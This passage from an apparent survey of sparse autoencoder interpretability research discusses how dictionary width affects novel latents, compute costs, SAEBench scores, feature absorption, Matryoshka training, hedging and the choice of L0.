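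Of the 1,536 latents in the wider GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel relative to the 768-latent SAE. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the narrower SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent was active than on other tokens, while the wider SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 novel latents.

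Adding all the novel latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The wider SAE's error is 18% lower than the narrower one's, so the new latents account for about half of the improvement and finer versions of old latents account for the rest. This split is hard to interpret because adding latents without removing any also raises L0. The same problem affects *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the method, where the combined dictionaries had lower error than ordinary SAEs with the same number of latents but usually had more latents active.

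Leask and colleagues checked the 0.7 threshold by comparing SAEs of equal width, where few latents should count as novel. About 6% did, compared with 43% between the two widths.

The threshold can still classify combinations of old directions as new. If a latent in the wide SAE is an equal mix of three perpendicular directions from the narrow SAE, its cosine similarity to each is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it counts as novel.

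A sparsity penalty encourages latents that combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE can describe any colored shape with six latents, one for each color and shape, by activating two at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, it needs to activate only one, so a wide SAE may learn "blue square" in place of "blue" and "square".

To look for latents that combine several concepts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and astronomy. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the matching latent from five descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

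The meta-SAE's directions resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that many latents in the wide dictionary combine concepts that a narrow dictionary already represents. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these concepts only partly account for the wide dictionary's latents.

It is also uncertain whether a wider dictionary keeps the concepts of a narrower one. The forum critique found counterparts in the widest Claude SAE for only 7 of 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for the narrowest. The concepts without a listed counterpart included phishing attacks and political revolution. By the frequency rule, concepts with a latent at one million should usually have one at 34 million. But as a reader replied, Anthropic's published lists were probably not exhaustive, so the missing counterparts are weak evidence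 that the concepts disappeared.

### Would full coverage cost more than the model?

Templeton and colleagues think they are probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Sonnet, even at the one layer they studied, though they have no estimate of the number of features. They expect that finding all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, and conclude that the field needs significantly more efficient algorithms.

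The number matters because compute grows with its square. Readers of the forum critique proposed several estimates, based on a guess that Sonnet is about the size of Meta's Llama 70B, with 70 billion parameters and a residual stream of about 8,200 dimensions. The table also includes a guess by Chris Olah of Anthropic that Sonnet has over a billion features. The table assumes 80 layers, 15 trillion pretraining tokens, 2,600 SAE training tokens per latent, no dead latents, and code that skips inactive latents.

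| Features per layer | Basis for the estimate | SAE compute for one layer, relative to pretraining | SAE compute for all 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million | Encoder has as many parameters as the model | 0.05% | 4% |
| 67 million | Square of the residual stream's dimension | 3% | 2.4 times |
| 500 million | 6 billion bits of memorized information, 12 bits per feature | 1.7 times | 135 times |
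| 1 billion | Olah's guess | 6.8 times | 540 times |

Under these assumptions, covering every layer takes more compute than pretraining once there are more than about 43 million features per layer. Covering a single layer takes more compute than pretraining above about 385 million features. Anthropic's claim therefore holds for three of the four estimates.

The total for all layers is probably too high. Each layer's residual stream contains most of what was in the layer before, so 80 separate SAEs would relearn many of the same features. A dictionary shared between layers could avoid some of this duplication.

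The calculation also assumes the current training method. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both suggest mixtures of experts, which Switch SAEs later used. Templeton and colleagues also suggest using gradients from the subject model to learn rare features from fewer examples.

Researchers interested in particular concepts could instead choose training text where those concepts are more common. One reader of the critique reported training an SAE only on chess data, and all its features were about chess. If a dataset made a one-in-a-billion concept a hundred times more common, the SAE would need 10 million latents and 26 billion tokens under the frequency rule, and compute would fall 10,000-fold. The results from the SAEs trained only on medical text are consistent with this idea, since those SAEs explained more variance than general ones of the same size. The approach would fail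 if the model represents the concept too weakly, and researchers would have to know in advance which concepts they wanted.

A reconstruction can also include a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of two latents, one for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State, that could together specify New York City. This combination may be enough to reconstruct the activation, but someone looking for New York City would have to know which latents to check.

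Leask and colleagues doubt that there is a complete list to find. If wider SAEs keep building combinations such as "blue square", the number of possible latents grows much faster than the number of basic concepts, and the dictionary can keep growing even if the model represents no more basic concepts. They recommend choosing a width to suit the task, but their method does not identify that width. They tested only two language models and no SAEs with millions of latents, so they could not check whether new concepts or combinations dominate at the widths where the cost becomes prohibitive.

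## Benchmark scores that rise and then fall with width

A wide dictionary can have a latent for a concept and still represent the concept badly, because the latent may stay inactive on some examples of the concept or several latents may each cover part of it. Scores on the first tests of latent quality mostly improved with width, but scores on some later benchmarks get worse as dictionaries grow.

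### Early tests that favored wide dictionaries

Gao and colleagues tested whether simple token patterns could explain when a latent activates. They used Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that starts from up to 16 passages on which the latent is active. For each passage, it finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent to at least half its original strength. It then replaces individual tokens with a blank to see which ones matter. The resulting set of short phrases with gaps is the explanation.

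In GPT-2 small, these patterns worked best for dictionaries with many latents and few of them active per token. Gao and colleagues also replaced each latent's activation with the value its patterns predicted and ran the model on the result. Prediction loss was lower for wider and sparser SAEs. The best one beat predicting each token from the previous token alone, but the patterns still missed most of what the SAE's own reconstruction preserved.

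Another test measured how widely a latent affects the model's output. Gao and colleagues removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token, at that position and later ones. They summarized the changes as

(sum of absolute changes)² / (sum of squared changes × number of changes)

The result is 1/4 if a removal changes one score out of four, and 1 if it changes all four equally. The result was 10 to 14% for SAE latents and about 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. The effects generally became sparser with more latents and with larger k, but the trend with k reversed at k = 512, where the SAEs learn dense solutions.

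Both tests score latents one at a time, which favors specialized latents. A token pattern can perfectly explain a latent that activates only on the word "short". If a wide dictionary split one latent for words starting with S into a hundred latents for single words, the average explanation score would rise, even though no latent would represent the letter any more.

### Trends in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents for SAEBench. The subject models were Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. They also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to about a million latents. The table gives the direction of each trend for designs other than Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries:

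| Score | What it tests | 4k to 65k latents, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope, 16k to 1M latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of loss recovered | The model's predictions with the reconstruction spliced in | Improves | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description where a latent activates | Improves | Improves |
| Sparse probing | The best single latent on 35 classification tasks | Nearly flat | Varies with layer |
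| Absorption | Whether latents for first letters miss some words | Worsens | Worsens |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes one concept from a classifier | Worsens for most designs | Worsens |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting a concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | Worsens for most designs | Worsens |

The interpretability score could rise with dictionary width even if the descriptions of latents got no better. For each latent, GPT-4o mini writes a description and then predicts which of 14 passages activate it. Ten of the passages are random, and if none of those ten activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. Wide dictionaries have more rare latents, which random passages are less likely to activate.

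For SCR, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. They then set the latents most closely tied to gender, usually 20, to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is 15/35 = 0.43.

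A wider dictionary may spread gender over more latents, with separate ones for pronouns, names and job titles, so deleting 20 latents removes less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500, and most designs still did worse at larger widths. Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs both improved with width in this breakdown, although the paper describes Matryoshka as the only design that improved on such tests. The ReLU SAEs started from the lowest scores of any design.

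Undertraining could explain some of the decline. All the SAEs trained on 500 million tokens at the same learning rate, so the widest had a sixteenth as much data per latent as the narrowest. Under OpenAI's n^0.65 rule, the widest would have needed about six times as many tokens as the narrowest to be equally close to convergence. But TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents reached most of their final scores after 50 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not check this at 65,000 latents.

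### How a "starts with S" latent loses words

Of these trends, absorption has the best-understood cause. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", each with strength 1 along perpendicular directions. If an SAE had a latent for each feature, both latents would activate on "short", for a total L1 penalty of 2.

The SAE can lower its sparsity penalty while keeping the reconstruction exact. It adds the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent, and changes the encoder so that the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on "short". The penalty falls from 2 to 1, or to √2 (about 1.41) if every decoder direction must have length 1.

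Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that this change always lowers the loss when one feature occurs only together with another. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features occur, p₁₀ the probability that only the general one does, and δ the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the expected L1 cost is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

A narrow dictionary has no latent for "short", so "short" stays with the general latent. Each word that gains its own latent creates another opportunity for absorption. In this invented example, 10% of tokens start with S:

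| Tokens whose S-word has its own latent | L1 cost without absorption | L1 cost with full absorption | Share of S-words on which the general latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 9% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 10% |

Each additional word latent reduces the L1 penalty further but makes the general latent a worse detector of the letter. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of their k slots, which they can use to reduce the error elsewhere.

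Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", activated instead. Its direction had about a fifth of the first latent's cosine similarity with the letter direction, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

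They then checked whether the model used this contribution when asked for the word's first letter. Deleting the "short" latent hurt the model's answer far more than deleting any other latent. When they removed the letter direction from the latent first, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that absorption was more common in the wider and sparser ones. They also found it in every other SAE they tested.

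A strong enough sparsity penalty can also have the opposite effect, favoring one general latent over several specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) considers k related features, such as different fruits, that are active together and each differ from a shared direction by α. Representing them with one latent for the shared direction takes k − 1 fewer active latents but adds kα² to the squared error. If the penalty is λ per active latent, the shared latent gives a lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For two features and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, but here the specific features lose their latents and the general feature does not.

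### What the absorption score counts

Chanin and colleagues counted absorption only when the main latents for a letter were completely inactive and a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. They think this probably underestimates absorption. Their method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

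SAEBench uses a more flexible score. For each word, it divides the contribution to the letter direction from latents other than the main ones by the total contribution from all latents. If the main latents contribute 0.2 and the others 0.6, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

Under the benchmark's settings, any other active latent that overlaps positively with the letter direction counts as absorbing, even if the overlap is accidental. This inflates the score but does not easily explain the trend with width, since wider dictionaries have no more active latents at a fixed L0.

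The choice of test words matters more, because Karvonen and colleagues test every suitable token in the model's vocabulary once, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. Wider dictionaries mostly add latents for rarer words, so the absorption score may rise faster with width than the share of ordinary text that absorption affects.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a remedy that changes only the training loss. They order the latents and define five nested groups, the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents. Each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss is the sum of their reconstruction errors.

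Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. On the word "short", the first group alone has a squared error of 1 if the "starts with S" latent is active and 2 if it is not, so absorption now increases that part of the loss. This discourages absorption only across groups, so a word latent in the same group as the letter latent could still absorb it.

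Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Relative training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

The lower explained variance corresponds to 7% more reconstruction error. If error falls with width as it does for Gemma Scope SAEs on the same model (slopes of 0.12 to 0.23, fitted without an error floor), a Matryoshka SAE would need 1.4 to 1.8 times as many latents to match the BatchTopK error. This estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded. At larger L0, the language model's loss with the SAE spliced in was similar for the two designs, so much of the extra error may have little effect on predictions.

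The number of groups affects the trade-off between reconstruction and absorption. With three groups, the SAE recovered more of the model's loss but did worse on absorption and SCR. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but loss recovered and interpretability became much worse. Giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss also improved reconstruction but worsened absorption.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every score as width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but absorption worsened slightly even for this design.

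The advantage does not extend to every subject model. Matryoshka SAEs had no lead in SCR on Pythia-160M, and they represented the board no better than other designs did on a model trained only on chess games. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* adds that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs, or SAEs of different sparsity, learn the same latents.

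### Feature mixing in narrow dictionaries

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together because this lowers the reconstruction error.

In one of their examples, a general feature occurs alone 30% of the time and together with a more specific one 10% of the time, both with strength 1. An SAE with one latent pointing exactly along the general feature has an average squared error of 0.100, all from the missing specific feature. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees toward the specific feature cuts the error to 0.070, but the latent then represents neither feature cleanly.

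One test for hedging in real SAEs is to add 64 latents to a trained SAE and continue training. If the old latents had been mixing in the features that the new latents pick up, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, this shift was far larger at widths of 4,096 or fewer, but it was still above chance at 65,536.

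Hedging is worse in narrower dictionaries and absorption is worse in wider ones, so the quality of a single latent could peak at an intermediate width. That width would depend on the concept, because a common concept gets its own latent at a smaller width than a rare one does, and specialized latents also start firing in place of that latent at a smaller width.

The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, so they reduce absorption but increase hedging. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest of five groups had about a third of the largest group's weight. This SAE did better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on TPP, sparse probing and the number of latents per letter. SCR instead improved when the small groups had larger weights. TPP and SCR should measure the same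 thing, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why the two disagreed.

### Feature mixing when L0 is wrong

Sparsity can make latents mix features even when the dictionary has enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features, adding some of each feature that tended to occur with its own and subtracting some of each that tended not to.

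The mixing lowers reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true feature directions had an error of 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lower error would therefore select the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 18, which is too high for these data, some latents were also mixed, but many were still correct.

The correct L0 is unknown for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their artificial data. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also did best near 200. They recommend using the overlap mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low, since some overlap curves are nearly flat over a wide range.

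An L0 of 200 is much higher than the k = 32 or 50 used in many scaling-law sweeps. If 200 is about right, those sweeps measured how quickly error falls in dictionaries that mix features. The correct L0 probably rises with width, because a wider dictionary covers more of the features present on each token. A fixed L0 would then be further below the correct value at larger widths, and some of the decline in benchmark scores would come from an L0 that is too low. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. Comparing each width at its own best L0 would separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

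### Whether the dictionaries or the tests cause the decline

There is strong evidence that absorption is a real property of dictionaries. Absorption appears in artificial data with known features, follows from the training loss, and affects how the model spells a real word. Matryoshka training reduces it about tenfold at the same width, so the score depends on how the SAE learned its latents and does not automatically fall as width increases.

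More varied training data also makes absorption worse in some cases. In the replay study, Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of different activations at a fixed training length and scored 24 SAEs on SAEBench. At 32,000 and 64,000 latents, absorption rose with more varied data, even as reconstruction improved. Sparse probing scores barely changed and interpretability remained high. Absorption probably rose because more varied text lets the SAE learn more word-specific latents, which then fire in place of general ones. The changes were small and each setting had only one run, but they suggest that longer training on fresh data would not fix absorption.

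The case is weaker for SCR and TPP. The two metrics gave conflicting results on the weights in Matryoshka training, and TPP scores were higher at L0 values above 400 while SCR scores were not. TPP scores were also higher for SAEs trained on a randomly initialized Pythia model than for SAEs trained on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing TPP between models, because the classifiers start from a much lower accuracy on the random model. Even so, a high TPP score alone does not show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned.

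Absorption also removes little information from the dictionary as a whole. The "short" latent still includes the letter direction, so combining several latents can recover what the main latent misses. The decline matters most when a single latent must detect every case of a concept, such as deception.

The supervised tests, like the 61 probe tasks, use common concepts such as first letters, professions and gender. The benchmark therefore measures the damage to common concepts but not the gain in coverage of rarer ones.
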